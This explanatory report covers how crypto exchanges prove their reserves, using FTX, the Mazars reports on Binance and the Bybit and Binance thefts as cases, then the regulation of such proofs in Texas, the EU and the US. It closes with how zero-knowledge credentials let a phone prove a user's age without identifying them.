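A proof that forbids negative balances would expose the $8 billion shortfall. The looser rule that Binance adopted in 2023 offsets a customer's loans against their other holdings. Under that rule, Alameda's account would pass because its $9 billion in holdings exceeds its $8 billion in loans, and the exchange would appear to hold everything it owes. If customers then tried to withdraw their $10 billion, the exchange would have only $2 billion and a large amount of its own tokens to pay them with.

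Bankman-Fried reasoned similarly. According to the CFTC, he told an FTX executive that he was not worried about Alameda's debt because its FTT covered it. Alameda valued its FTT at the market price, but it held so much that selling would have sharply lowered that price. Enrico Bottazzi later described a similar attack on Binance's first zero-knowledge system, using an invented customer rather than a real company like Alameda.

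A haircut on the collateral would have helped. If FTT had counted for half its listed price, Alameda's $9 billion of collateral would have counted as $4.5 billion, and its account would have failed the check. But the exchange chooses the haircut, and FTX had a strong incentive to set a small one for FTT.

A proof of coins alone would have left out ordinary dollars. To include them, FTX would have needed a bank or an auditor to confirm the balance, so customers would again have relied on the kind of check that had already failed. An auditor would also have had to notice that some of the accounts belonged to Alameda.

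A proof of reserves would not have revealed the "allow negative flag" either, because an exchange can pass the check while one customer has permission to withdraw all its funds the next day.

FTX could also have declined to publish anything. Gautam Chhugani, a Bernstein analyst interviewed in *Binance says ‘proof of reserves’ can restore trust in the crypto industry* (Schwartz, 2022), thought that a proof would have exposed FTX, and that FTX "would never adopt something like this" for that reason. Customers can treat a refusal as a warning only when most other exchanges publish, which was not the case in 2022. The investor Nic Carter, who had long campaigned for such proofs, said there had been little appetite for them until that week.

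A sound proof of reserves, with honest bank confirmations and a strict rule on borrowing, would very probably have exposed FTX by mid-2022. But FTX could have avoided each of those conditions without breaking any cryptography.

### The rush to publish, and the Mazars report

On 8 November 2022, three days before FTX filed for bankruptcy, Binance's chief executive Changpeng Zhao called on all exchanges to publish proofs of reserves. The next day, eight others promised to do so. Schwartz also reported that the entrepreneur Vinny Lingham called proof of reserves a distraction, because customers needed to know what an exchange owed, and that Dante Disparte of Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, said a proof without an independent audit deserved only as much trust as the company that published it.

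Binance hired the accounting firm Mazars to answer this objection. In a December report, Mazars compared the bitcoin Binance held with the bitcoin it owed customers. Mazars carried out "agreed-upon procedures", meaning it performed a fixed list of checks and gave no overall opinion.

cvj.ch reports that Mazars arrived at two figures. By one count Binance held about 97% of the bitcoin it owed, and by the other 101%. The difference came from customers who had borrowed bitcoin and pledged other coins, which a report on bitcoin alone omits. If Mazars ignored such loans, Binance was about 3% short, and if it counted them as money that Binance would get back, there was a small surplus. Both figures are defensible.

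Jesse Powell, a co-founder of the exchange Kraken, objected that the report included negative balances and that Binance had signed nothing with its keys. A former member of the US accounting standards board pointed out that it did not cover Binance's own finances or evaluate its internal controls. According to cvj.ch, the doubts contributed to withdrawals of about $5 billion. Later that month Mazars suspended such work for all its crypto clients, citing concern about how the public understood the reports.

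One of those clients was Crypto.com. Its public report still showed balances from 7 December 2022 almost four years later, according to *Crypto.com’s Proof-of-Reserves Gap Fuels Transparency Questions* (Smith, 2026), an article its publisher labels as generated without human review. An old report doesn't help somebody decide whether to deposit coins today, though it doesn't mean that any money is missing.

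### Who publishes, and who can check

In 2024 Monperrus, the computer scientist who tested OKX's signatures, tried to rerun the proofs of several exchanges and found that very few could be checked properly.

OKX and BitMEX passed. OKX published monthly proofs for 22 coins, and its software confirmed both the assets and the liabilities. To repeat the check, a customer had to download about 2.4 GB of data and run programs in two programming languages with little documentation. BitMEX's proof covered only bitcoin, but it included a complete list of what the exchange owed, with each balance split into pieces to protect privacy. In one test, the software found a balance of 3,000 satoshis (hundred-millionths of a bitcoin) as two entries of 1,294 and 1,706. Checking BitMEX's assets required a full copy of the Bitcoin blockchain, and users still had to decide for themselves whether the listed keys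 belonged to BitMEX.

Kraken did not pass, because customers could download only their own path through the tree and Kraken had not published the code to check it. Its website displayed a message saying that it had found the customer's account, which Monperrus called "proof-of-reserve theater". The derivatives exchange Deribit had published a description of the calculation but no working code. Monperrus did like Kraken's use of outside accountants, because they could run the check for customers who lack the skills.

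| Exchange | Date of the evidence | How often | Coins | Can outsiders rerun the liabilities check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OKX | 2024 | Monthly | 22 | Yes |
| BitMEX | 2024 | "Biweekly" | Bitcoin | Yes |
| Kraken | 2024 | Every six months | 7 | No |
| Binance | November 2026 | Monthly, with extra reports after a theft | 10 in the first extra report | Yes, with Binance's open-source tool |

Coinbase, the largest US exchange, publishes audited accounts as a listed company but offers no comparable proof for its customers' balances.

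### Borrowed money, outside debts and sister companies

The clearest case of money arriving just in time for a check involved Tether, the company that issues the stablecoin USDT, rather than an exchange's cryptographic proof. An accounting firm examined Tether's dollar reserves in September 2017. New York's attorney general later found that Bitfinex, an exchange under the same management, had moved $382 million into Tether's bank account on the day of the examination. The companies settled in 2021 without admitting wrongdoing. A cryptographic signature proving control of the money would not have revealed the problem, because Tether did control the money that evening.

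Alameda's borrowing shows how debts outside the tree can harm customers. Alameda had borrowed as much as $10 billion from lenders other than FTX, according to the CFTC. Even an accurate proof of FTX's liabilities in April 2022 would not have included these loans, because the lenders were not FTX's customers and the borrower was a different company. When crypto prices crashed that May, the lenders demanded their money back. Alameda could not pay, so it took several billion dollars more from FTX.

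Adding only Alameda's accounts would not have helped either. The SEC counted more than 100 entities in Bankman-Fried's group, and someone would have had to examine all of them as of the same date and cancel out what they owed one another.

### How many customers can an exchange leave out?

An exchange can also shrink its apparent debts by leaving customers out of the tree. Each omitted customer who checks will notice. Suppose the exchange omits *k* customers, and each of them checks with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that a given customer doesn't check is 1 − *p*, so the chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance that at least one notices is therefore:

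1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

| Customers omitted | If 0.1% check | If 1% check |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 10,000 | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% |

Customer checks at these rates are more likely to expose a large fraud than a small one. To hide $8 billion by omitting accounts of $8,000 each, an exchange would have to leave out a million customers. If 0.1% of them checked, about a thousand would find their accounts missing. The exchange could instead omit ten accounts of $800 million each, but customers that rich can pay someone to check for them.

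Now suppose the hole is $80 million. The exchange needs to omit only 10,000 accounts of $8,000 each, and it can choose dormant ones because it knows who hasn't logged in for years and who has never downloaded a proof. If one in 100,000 of these customers checks, the chance of detection is about 10%.

There are no reliable public figures on how many customers check their records, though exchanges could count how many download them. The 0.1% here is only an illustration. Monperrus thinks most users neither understand these proofs nor have the skills to verify them, which suggests a low rate. A button on the exchange's own website would raise it, but customers who press it are trusting the exchange to check itself.

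No large exchange is publicly known to have been caught omitting customers in this way, but that is weak evidence of honesty because so few people may be checking. An exchange can also dismiss a single complaint, though it would struggle to dismiss a thousand in the same week.

### The thefts at Bybit and Binance

All of this concerns exchanges that lie. An honest exchange can also lose its customers' coins the day after a flawless proof.

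In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion, mostly in ether, from the exchange Bybit. Bybit's reserve reports had shown full backing before the theft. It replaced the ether within days, partly with loans from other crypto companies, and then published a report that showed full backing again. Bybit disclosed the loans, but such a report shows the same ratio whether a company bought its coins or borrowed them.

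The theft from Binance was about four times larger. It began at 20:05 UTC on 29 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Probes Wider Breach After Estimated $6.3 Billion Theft* (2026), and the analysis firm TRM Labs traced $6.36 billion in transfers across ten blockchains. In roughly 20 minutes, the thieves emptied hot wallets, whose keys an exchange keeps on online computers so that it can pay withdrawals automatically. Basis Desk's *Binance Releases ZK Reserve Proof After Hack* (2026), an AI-written summary of reporting by Unchained, adds that outside investigators suspected a break-in to Binance's internal signing system rather than the theft of its master keys. Even a perfect proof of assets would have missed such a weakness, because it shows only that an exchange can sign with its keys and doesn't rule out someone else making the exchange sign.

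That evening customers wanted to know whether Binance could afford the loss. White (2026), in *Attacker gets away with up to $3 billion from Binance*, compared what the thieves still held, which early estimates put at $1.5 billion to $3 billion, with an insurance fund of about $1.3 billion. White concluded that unless someone recovered more of the money, Binance would have to use its own capital or let customers down. Binance's proofs of reserves could not answer the customers' question, because a ratio of 100% does not show whether the company has another $6 billion of its own.

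Binance had the money or could raise it. Binance (2026) announced on 31 October that it had set aside more than $6.34 billion and had already replaced 90% of the stolen assets. It said the funds came from its treasury and two emergency reserves. A proof of reserves can't confirm where the funds came from, because the tree wouldn't include any loan Binance took out to raise them.

Binance took a new snapshot at 00:00 UTC on 31 October, about 28 hours after the theft. It covered ten major coins, fewer than the previous report, and Binance stated that all ten were fully backed. The 10% of the stolen assets still missing, worth about $630 million, was in other tokens that were harder to buy, so the statement could be true while Binance was still short of tokens it owed. Binance disclosed this shortfall, but a less candid exchange could hide one by reporting only the coins it fully backed.

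Whale Alert's *Binance proof-of-reserves shows USDT holdings down 7.95%* (2026) compared the new snapshot with the previous one. Customers' USDT holdings had fallen by 7.95% to 29.48 billion, while their bitcoin holdings had risen slightly. These figures are what Binance owed its customers, and a theft of coins from an exchange does not change what it owes, so they do not measure the theft.

The proof itself took longer. Binance needs 40 to 50 hours to generate one, and it reopened withdrawals on 1 November, before this one was ready. NewsBTC's *Binance Publishes New Proof-of-Reserves Snapshot Following October Attack* (2026) reports that Binance announced its completion on 2 November. On 12 November Binance said that it had replaced everything and published another snapshot. According to Basis Desk's *Binance Covers $6.3B Exploit, Awaits ZK Reserves Proof* (2026), the page showed the following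 ratios the next day, when the proof behind them was still unfinished:

| Coin | Reserves as a share of what Binance owed |
|---|---|
| Bitcoin | 100.05% |
| Ether | 100.02% |
| USDT | 104.34% |

The USDT figure included about 307 million coins held by outside custodians, so customers had to rely on those companies as well as the blockchain.

### What regular proofs add

Defenders of proofs of reserves can accept most of these limits and still argue that regular proofs make fraud harder to keep up. If an exchange omits the same 100 customers from every monthly proof, and 0.1% of customers check each time, the chance that someone notices is about 10% in the first month and 70% over a year. The yearly figure assumes that customers decide afresh each month whether to check, and it would be lower if some never check. An exchange that borrows coins for each snapshot has to find a willing lender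 twelve times a year, and each lender could reveal the loan.

FTX had none of these problems. It could reassure customers with general statements that they had nothing to compare with. Had it published a monthly proof, from mid-2022 it would have had to choose each time between omitting customers, borrowing billions of dollars and relying on the price of FTT. Each published root would also have committed FTX to a version of its debts that investigators could later compare with its ledger. That would have solved only part of the investigators' problem. John Ray, who took over FTX in bankruptcy, said the hard part was tracing assets and distinguishing customers' deposits from the company's funds, according to Finance Magnates' *FTX Bankruptcy Team Releases Second Investigative Report; $7B Recovered*.

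More broadly, Carter argued to Schwartz that an exchange has to hold everything it owes because it never knows when a big withdrawal will come. A proof lets it show that it does, without waiting for a law. Yesha Yadav, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, warned that if the public can watch an exchange sell its assets, people may panic and cause the run that the proof was meant to prevent.

Binance's customers withdrew billions after the theft. The surplus and ratio that Basis Desk reported imply that Binance owed customers about 24.4 billion USDT on 13 November, down from 29.5 billion on 31 October. If the two figures count the same accounts, the balance fell by about a sixth in two weeks. Binance met those withdrawals, which is better evidence that the coins existed than a ratio on its website. But customers can test an exchange this way only by withdrawing their money, and at FTX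 the last to try lost theirs.

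## Do financial regulators and auditors accept proof of reserves?

Regulators have shown little interest in cryptographic proofs of reserves, perhaps because they can demand an exchange's records, while customers have to rely on what it publishes. US officials warned investors in 2023 not to rely on reserve reports, though none of the officials' published objections concerns the cryptography. Lawmakers in Texas, Brussels and Washington have since left the checking to accountants and supervisors.

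### Audits, attestations and agreed-upon procedures

An accountant can check an exchange's reserves in several ways, and some support much stronger conclusions than others. Suppose again that an exchange owes its customers 20 coins, has only 12 of its own, and borrows 8 from a friend for the day of the check.

In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the exchange settles on a list of checks and the accountant carries them out. For example, the accountant might check whether certain addresses held 20 coins at midnight. The accountant reports the result but gives no opinion on whether these were the right checks or whether 20 coins is enough. Mazars' 2022 report on Binance was of this type.

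In an attestation, an accountant gives a conclusion on one specific claim, such as "at midnight the exchange held at least as many coins as it owed its customers", and decides how much testing the claim needs. Under American standards, the conclusion can carry "limited assurance" (moderate confidence) or "reasonable assurance" (high confidence). An examination with reasonable assurance gives as much confidence as an audit, as Ho explains in *Accounting organizations urge banking agencies to specify AICPA standards for monthly exam*. But that confidence applies only to the one claim, which is true here even though 8 of the coins are borrowed.

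An audit covers all of the company's financial statements. The 8 coins borrowed from the friend should appear there as a debt, and a competent auditor should find that debt by reading contracts and tracing large transfers, although FTX's auditors missed far bigger ones.

| Type of report | Who chooses the tests | What the accountant concludes | Would the loan come to light? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed-upon procedures | The exchange | Nothing beyond the result of each check | Only if the exchange asked for a check on loans |
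| Accountant's attestation | The accountant | Whether one claim is correct | Only if the claim covers borrowing |
| Audit | The accountant | Whether the accounts as a whole are fair | Yes, if the auditor does the job properly |

A cryptographic proof of reserves establishes roughly the same claim as the attestation. It makes the arithmetic more certain, but nobody involved can ask where the 8 coins came from.

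### The objections from US officials

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for audits of US listed companies and inspects the firms that do them. In an *Investor Advisory* (2023), PCAOB staff told customers to exercise "extreme caution" with proof of reserve reports. The staff were giving their own views rather than the Board's, and the PCAOB has no authority over these reports.

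| Objection from PCAOB staff | Would a sound cryptographic proof answer it? |
|---|---|
| The report probably leaves out what the exchange owes | Yes for customers' balances, no for other debts |
| The exchange may have borrowed the assets | No |
| The report covers a single moment | Partly, because an exchange can publish proofs more often |
| The report gives no assurance about internal controls or governance | No |
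| Exchanges choose different tests and standards, so results vary | Partly, if exchanges all use the same public program |
| Managers decide whether to publish, and in what form | No |

The staff were writing about reports that accounting firms and other companies prepare for exchanges, and did not discuss Merkle trees or zero-knowledge proofs, so the advisory is weak evidence of how the PCAOB would view a cryptographic proof. The objection about liabilities was also out of date for some exchanges. Binance had launched its zero-knowledge proof of liabilities a month before the advisory, and even Mazars had compared Binance's bitcoin with what the exchange owed. The objections about borrowing and controls remain much stronger, because nobody has yet found a cryptographic answer to either.

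In July 2023, the SEC's chief accountant, Paul Munter, published *The Potential Pitfalls of Purported Crypto "Assurance" Work*. He objected to crypto companies that hire an accounting firm for a limited review and then market it as an "audit", or even as something more precise than an audit. He warned accounting firms that they could be liable for fraud if a client misdescribes their work. He said a firm that discovers this should consider publicly cutting ties with the client, known as a "noisy withdrawal", and telling the SEC if that isn't enough.

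Munter also warned that firms hoping to audit an exchange could compromise their independence by doing limited work for it first. The SEC can suspend accountants who break its independence rules.

Munter's statement has no legal force, but the rules on fraud and independence do. He describes several ways an accounting firm could get into trouble by taking on a crypto client, but gives no standard for doing the work well. That probably discouraged some firms, although Mazars had already stopped such work seven months before the statement.

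### What lawmakers required instead

Texas passed a law on exchanges in 2023. The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) has applied to exchanges since December 2024, although countries could give existing firms until July 2026 to comply. The US GENIUS Act of 2025 covers stablecoin issuers but not exchanges.

| Law | Main duty | Who checks | How often | Role of a cryptographic proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
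| Texas | Keep customers' funds separate and available | An independent accountant and state examiners | Annual report | Could support the report, but replaces the accountant only if the state agrees |
| MiCA | Keep clients' coins separate, and compensate clients for some losses | National supervisors | Continuing supervision, with statements to clients at least every three months | None specified |
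| GENIUS Act | Hold safe reserves against all coins issued | An accounting firm and the issuer's regulator | Monthly report, from 2027 | None specified |

The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 1666* passed both chambers without a vote against it. It applies to licensed exchanges that have more than 500 customers in Texas or hold at least $10 million of customers' funds. These exchanges may not mix customers' funds with their own, or hold them in a way that might stop customers from withdrawing the full amount. FTX, which left customers' dollars in Alameda's bank accounts, would have broken at least the rule on withdrawals.

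The Act splits the checking between customers and an auditor, much as a Merkle sum tree does. Each customer can look up their own balance at least once a quarter. An auditor can see the same information for every customer at any time, but under pseudonyms, and so can add up the debts without learning who is owed what.

However, the Act includes no technical link between what customers see and what the auditor sees. A dishonest exchange could show Cara her 8 coins on her screen but leave her out of the auditor's list. That would be illegal, and the auditor might discover it by writing to a sample of customers. If the exchange also had to publish a Merkle root for the auditor's list, Cara could check for herself whether the list included her coins.

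The exchange files a report with the Texas Department of Banking within 90 days of the end of its financial year. The report states what the exchange owes, gives "evidence" of the assets it holds, and includes an attestation by an independent certified public accountant. An exchange can instead file an audit that meets the federal standards for listed companies. The Act does not define "evidence", so signatures from the exchange's blockchain addresses presumably could count. The banking commissioner may also accept "alternative information" if doing so serves the Act's purposes and the public interest, which would let Texas try a zero-knowledge proof without a new law.

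In *Texas Takes Proof of Reserves Bull by the Horns*, the Texas Blockchain Council, an industry group, presented the Act as a proof of reserves law, though the Act does not contain the phrase "proof of reserves".

The commissioner can examine an exchange's records, must keep their contents confidential, and can act against the exchange's licence. Financial regulators usually handle private records this way. A zero-knowledge proof protects the records from the public and from rivals, but it is less useful when the checker already has the right to see everything.

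MiCA takes a similar approach. An exchange must keep clients' coins separate from its own, both on the blockchain and legally, so that its creditors cannot claim them if it fails. If it loses clients' coins in an incident for which it is responsible, it must compensate the clients up to the coins' market value. This covers thefts like those from Bybit and Binance, which a proof of reserves does not prevent, but clients can recover only what the exchange is able to pay. National supervisors can inspect an exchange's offices, suspend its services and fine it.

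### Monthly reports on stablecoins

The GENIUS Act, which takes effect on 18 January 2027, has no role for Merkle trees, but this is little evidence of what Congress thinks of the technology. Exchanges use Merkle trees to prove their debts to customers, which are private, while their coins are visible on a blockchain. A stablecoin issuer's debts are the coins it has issued, which anyone can count. Its reserves are mostly bank deposits and government securities, which somebody has to confirm with the bank.

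The GENIUS Act requires issuers to publish a monthly report of the coins they have issued and the reserves behind them. The chief executive and chief financial officer must certify the report, and an outside accounting firm must examine it. The Center for Audit Quality's *Audit in Action What Does the GENIUS Act Require of Accountants* notes that this type of report is commonly called "proof of reserves". PCAOB staff had warned investors about reports with that name two years before Congress passed the Act.

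Congress addressed several of the staff's objections through legislation rather than cryptography. The law now requires issuers to publish a report and specifies what it must cover, and an executive who certifies a false report can face criminal penalties. Issuers may also use their reserves only for certain purposes, such as redeeming coins (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

Regulators must still decide how thorough the monthly examination should be. Ho reports that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and its affiliate, the Center for Audit Quality, want regulators to specify the AICPA's attestation standards. The Center thinks the examination should provide reasonable assurance. The AICPA also wants regulators to build on its criteria for stablecoin reports, which accountants already use. These criteria set out what an issuer should disclose, including how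 it valued each type of asset. They are a professional standard, so they bind an issuer only if it adopts them or a regulator requires them. Both organisations represent accountants, who would earn fees from the examinations.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, published its proposed rules early in 2026. According to the law firm Dechert's summary, *GENIUS Act*, each report would show the reserves at noon on the last day of a month, and the issuer would have until noon on the last day of the next month to publish it. The figures could therefore be a month old, and the issuer would know exactly when it needed to have the money, as Tether did in 2017. The Center for Audit Quality suggested that regulators could pick a random day each month or order surprise examinations.

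The OCC will also collect its own figures from stablecoin issuers. It finalised weekly and quarterly reporting forms on 21 October 2026, the same day it issued its final rule (*OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework*, 2026). The weekly reports will start on 25 January 2027 if the White House budget office approves (*OCC Finalizes Weekly and Quarterly Reporting Forms for Payment Stablecoin Issuers*, 2026). In the draft versions, the weekly form on reserves was confidential and the quarterly one public, according to KPMG's *GENIUS Act OCC and FDIC Proposed Reporting Forms for PPSIs* (2026). Under that arrangement, the OCC would see recent, detailed figures while the public waited for the monthly report.

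The Center for Audit Quality, which represents accounting firms, advised against publicly naming the banks that hold an issuer's reserves, because readers might mistake a routine transfer between banks for a sign of trouble. It would rather have issuers disclose each institution's type and location. This approach limits disclosure without cryptography, but readers have to trust the accountant who saw the names.

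### The unfinished US law on exchanges

The United States still has no comparable federal law for exchanges. The main candidate is the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act, or CLARITY Act, which would make many exchanges register with the CFTC. Its July 2026 text, summarised in the Office of Senator Lummis' *Section-by-Section Digital Asset Market Clarity Act* (2026), would require exchanges to keep customers' funds separate and place them with a supervised custodian. With limited exceptions, neither an exchange nor its affiliates could trade against its customers, which would have restricted Alameda's role at FTX. An exchange would have to accept CFTC inspections as soon as it gave notice that it planned to register.

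The 17-page summary does not mention proof of reserves. The closest provision calls for a report to Congress on how blockchains could automate regulatory compliance. An earlier bill, the PROOF Act, would have required exchanges to undergo monthly proof of reserves inspections by an outside firm. Senators Thom Tillis and John Hickenlooper proposed it in December 2023, but Congress never passed it.

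The CLARITY Act may go the same way. The Senate Banking Committee approved it 15 to 9 in May 2026 (Office of Senator Lummis, *Lummis Releases Updated Clarity Act Text*). It failed a procedural vote in the full Senate on 15 September (PYMNTS, *Senate Voted No on Taking Crypto Seriously. What About Wall Street?*, 2026) and had still not passed in mid-November (Daodu, *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*, 2026). An industry study rated progress before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 as possible but unlikely (covered in Bulusu, *Democratic Senate can't thwart crypto rules but may slow regulatory process*, 2026). If the bill doesn't pass by then, it lapses and its supporters have to start again.

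### Slow regulators, or missing powers?

One explanation for this record is that regulators have been slow to adopt a better tool. PCAOB staff criticised reserve reports without discussing the cryptographic versions that already existed. Texas did not give customers a way to check the auditor's list, though it could have. Accountants also work more slowly than software. Ho reports that the AICPA and the Center for Audit Quality want regulators to label any real-time reserve figures as unexamined, because accountants' procedures usually look back at past data. Binance had a new proof ready about four days after the October theft, while a stablecoin issuer on the OCC's proposed schedule could have gone weeks without publishing anything new. FTX also failed despite having audits, which weakens the case made by officials who recommend them.

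The other explanation is that regulators need powers that no proof can supply. They have to be able to ask who lent the coins, read the contract, and punish a false answer. The staff's best objections, about borrowing and internal controls, call for these powers, and better cryptography would not remove them. An exchange with something to hide can also decline to publish a proof, as FTX probably would have done, but it cannot lawfully refuse an inspection. Regulators still have to use these powers well, and the SEC punished one of FTX's auditors only after the customers' money was gone.

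The need for powers to inspect and punish companies explains more of the record, including why lawmakers in Texas, Brussels and Washington all relied on regulators who have them. But proofs are still worth including, because an inspector with a list of debts doesn't know whether the exchange removed some customers from it. A published root would let those customers find out. The case for a proof is stronger where no inspector has the power to check the exchange, as with many exchanges outside the EU and the stricter American states.

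Regulators could find out how much a proof adds by requiring one alongside an ordinary examination. If customers found omissions that the accountants had missed, that would suggest regulators have been too slow to adopt proofs. If inspectors kept finding secret loans or weak controls at exchanges with sound proofs, that would show that inspectors' powers matter more than proofs. Texas could start with the annual reports that exchanges there have had to file under rules in force since September 2023. The Department of Banking could compare the debts in those reports with the totals in the exchanges' published proofs.

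## How can a phone prove someone's age without identifying them?

Governments already digitally sign the dates of birth stored in the chips of passports and identity cards, which gives age checks an advantage over proofs of reserves. Privacy is the harder problem, because each signature is a unique number, and websites that check it can also use it to recognise the person who shows it.

### From enrolment to a website

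Suppose Eva, who is 34, wants to visit websites that admit only adults. Her country's age app follows the EU's *Operational, Security, Product, and Architecture Specifications*, the blueprint for the age app that the EU is rolling out in 2026. She uses it like this:

1. Eva installs the app and enrols with an issuer, such as a public agency, a bank or a mobile operator. The issuer establishes her age from her national electronic ID, from identity checks that a bank has already made, or from a passport whose chip she reads with her phone.
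2. The issuer signs a credential containing one fact, "over 18: yes", and sends it to her phone, which stores it.
3. A website asks whether she is over 18. If she is browsing on a laptop, the website shows a QR code, which she scans with her phone.
4. Eva unlocks the app with a PIN or fingerprint and approves the request.
5. The website checks the issuer's signature, and checks that the issuer is on a list of trusted issuers published by the European Commission.

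Eva's credential protects her privacy by leaving out her name and date of birth. But if a 17-year-old enrols, the app cannot work out when they turn 18, so they have to enrol again after their birthday.

### Hidden fields under one signature

The EU's credential uses the mobile-document format, or mdoc, from the international standard ISO/IEC 18013-5. Several US states, including Arizona and California, issue driving licences in this format. A licence is the better illustration because it contains more personal information that the holder may want to withhold.

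The format uses selective disclosure. The issuer commits to each field by hashing it with a random number, known as a salt:

hash = SHA-256(random number, field name, value)

The issuer puts all the hashes in a list, adds the dates between which the licence is valid, and signs the whole list once. To prove that she is over 18, Eva sends the website the signed list and opens one field:

| Field | Value | What the website receives |
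|---|---|---|
| Name | Eva Novak | The hash |
| Date of birth | 12 April 1992 | The hash |
| Over 18 | Yes | The hash, the random number and "yes" |

The website hashes the opened field, finds the result in the list, and verifies the issuer's signature. The random numbers keep the other fields hidden.

To stop Eva from copying her licence to a friend's phone, the issuer also adds a public key, called the device key, to the signed list. The matching secret key sits in a secure chip in Eva's phone and never leaves it. Each time she uses the licence, the website sends a new random number and the chip signs it. A friend with only a copy of the file could not produce that signature. The sample credential in the EU's *Age Verification Profile* also has a device key, although the profile's current scope excludes device-bound credentials.

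The format hides Eva's date of birth, but sites can still link her visits. Suppose she uses her licence on a gambling site, which knows her name because she pays by card, and on a pornography site, which does not. Both sites receive the same signature from the issuer. If they compare their records, or a hacker steals both sets, the matching signature links her name to her visits to the pornography site. Removing the signature from the records would not prevent this, because the device key and the unopened hashes are also unique to her. Frigo and shelat (2024), in *Anonymous Credentials from ECDSA*, point out that even the expiry time can help to track someone.

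### Thirty credentials instead of one

The simplest remedy is to give Eva many credentials, each of which the app deletes after one use. The EU recommends batches of 30. Each credential has its own random number and signature, and ideally its own device key, so two websites that compare records find nothing in common. The issuer also has to make the times written into the credentials less precise, since two websites could otherwise match credentials from the same batch by a shared signing time such as 14:03:27.

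Eva's credentials should last for at most three months, so she has to identify herself again at least that often. If she needs an age check every two days, she will use up her batch of 30 credentials on day 60. The EU's template app has no automatic renewal, and the credential contains no date of birth from which the issuer could recalculate her age, so she has to repeat the enrolment. At this pace, she will enrol about six times a year instead of four, and the issuer can estimate from each early return how many age checks she has been making.

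Issuers could offer larger batches, since 30 is only a recommendation. A website could also record in Eva's account that she has passed, so she uses one credential per site rather than one per visit. But the site then has to recognise her whenever she returns, which is reasonable for a shop where she has an account but less so for a site she would rather visit anonymously.

Batches also burden issuers. In a country with 10 million users, issuers would have to produce 300 million signatures for one round of batches. In *EUDI Wallet & Anonymous Credentials* (2026), the cryptographer Anja Lehmann calls the method "expensive & cumbersome".

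Batches do not protect Eva from her issuer either. Suppose her bank issued the credentials and kept a list of which signatures it gave to whom. A website could send the bank the signature it received from Eva, and the bank could look up her name. Even a batch of 3,000 would not prevent this. The EU does not require issuers to keep such a list, but Eva has no way to check whether her bank does. One of the EU's enrolment methods reduces the risk by having the app check her passport on the phone and send the issuer no personal data. The issuer's list would then contain no names, though it could still show which 30 credentials went to the same phone.

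Frigo and shelat consider tracing by issuers a more serious flaw than tracking by websites, and report that it has delayed some uses of the format. Lehmann says ordinary signatures cannot prevent such tracing, however many credentials the issuer provides. The website has to see the signature to check it, and the issuer knows every signature it has made.

### Proving possession without showing the credential

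With a zero-knowledge proof, the website no longer needs to see the signature. Eva's phone proves that it holds a credential that would pass the website's checks, without sending the credential itself. Matteo Frigo and abhi shelat, two researchers at Google, designed such a proof for existing mdoc credentials. Their software library is called Longfellow.

The circuit for this proof has the following inputs:

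| Public: the website and the phone both know it | Secret: only the phone knows it |
|---|---|
| The issuer's public key | The signed list *L*, and the issuer's signature σ₁ on it |
| The field name "over 18" and the value "yes" | The field's random number *r* and its position in the list |
| A record of this session, which includes the website's new random number | The device key *d*, and the secure chip's signature σ₂ on the session record |
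| The current time | The credential's start and end dates |

The EU sets four conditions for its circuit, which in simplified notation are:

1. The issuer signed the credential: Verify(issuer's public key, *L*, σ₁) = 1.
2. The credential states that the holder is over 18: SHA-256(*r*, "over 18", yes) appears in *L*.
3. The phone holds the matching secret key: Verify(*d*, session record, σ₂) = 1, where *d* is the device key in *L*.
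4. The credential is in date: start < current time < end.

The website would have made these checks itself if Eva had sent the credential. The third condition also ties Eva's proof to one visit, so the website cannot save it and reuse it to pass an age check elsewhere.

The phone uses fresh randomness for each proof, so two proofs from the same credential contain nothing that websites could match or that the issuer could look up in its list. Eva could therefore use one credential for all 45 checks and would need to enrol only once in the quarter.

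In Eva's case, the zero-knowledge proof hides the signature and the device key, which selective disclosure leaves visible. It isn't needed to hide her date of birth, because her credential doesn't contain it. In other uses, the proof would also hide personal details that selective disclosure would reveal. *Zero Knowledge Proofs from Credentials*, from the non-profit Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), gives the example of a website that admits only residents of one country. With selective disclosure, a visitor would have to reveal a full address, but a zero-knowledge proof could confirm the country alone.

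The website still learns which issuer signed the credential. If Eva's issuer is a small bank with 2,000 users, she is hidden only among those 2,000. Frigo and shelat suggest proving instead that the issuer is on an approved list. Their proof also doesn't hide her internet address or browser cookies, which websites can use to recognise her without the credential.

### How the proof became fast enough

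Most issuers and phones sign with ECDSA, usually on an elliptic curve called P-256. ECDSA is secure and widely approved, but it is slow to work with in zero-knowledge systems. Many of them simulate P-256 arithmetic inside another number system, which takes 40 to 100 times as many operations. Frigo and shelat cite earlier systems for standard signatures that took 54 to 160 seconds per proof, which is too long for someone waiting to enter a website.

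Their design relies on a method from the early 1990s called sumcheck. It lets a website confirm a long calculation without repeating it. The phone first turns the claim "the circuit accepts my inputs" into claims about the sum of a formula's values over every combination of zeros and ones. Take a tiny formula:

g(*x*, *y*) = 2*x* + 3*y* + *xy*

Its four values are 0, 2, 3 and 6, so the phone claims a total of 11. The website checks the claim as follows:

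1. The phone adds up the values for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1 while leaving *x* open, and sends the result, 5*x* + 3. At *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 this gives 3 and 8, which add up to 11 as claimed.
2. The website picks a random value for *x*, say 4, at which 5*x* + 3 is 23. The phone sends the formula with *x* fixed at 4, which is 7*y* + 8. At *y* = 0 and *y* = 1 this gives 8 and 15, which add up to 23.
3. The website picks a random value for *y*, say 5, at which 7*y* + 8 is 43. It then calculates g(4, 5) itself and also gets 43.

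The website calculated g once rather than four times. With 20 variables it would still need only one calculation, instead of about a million.

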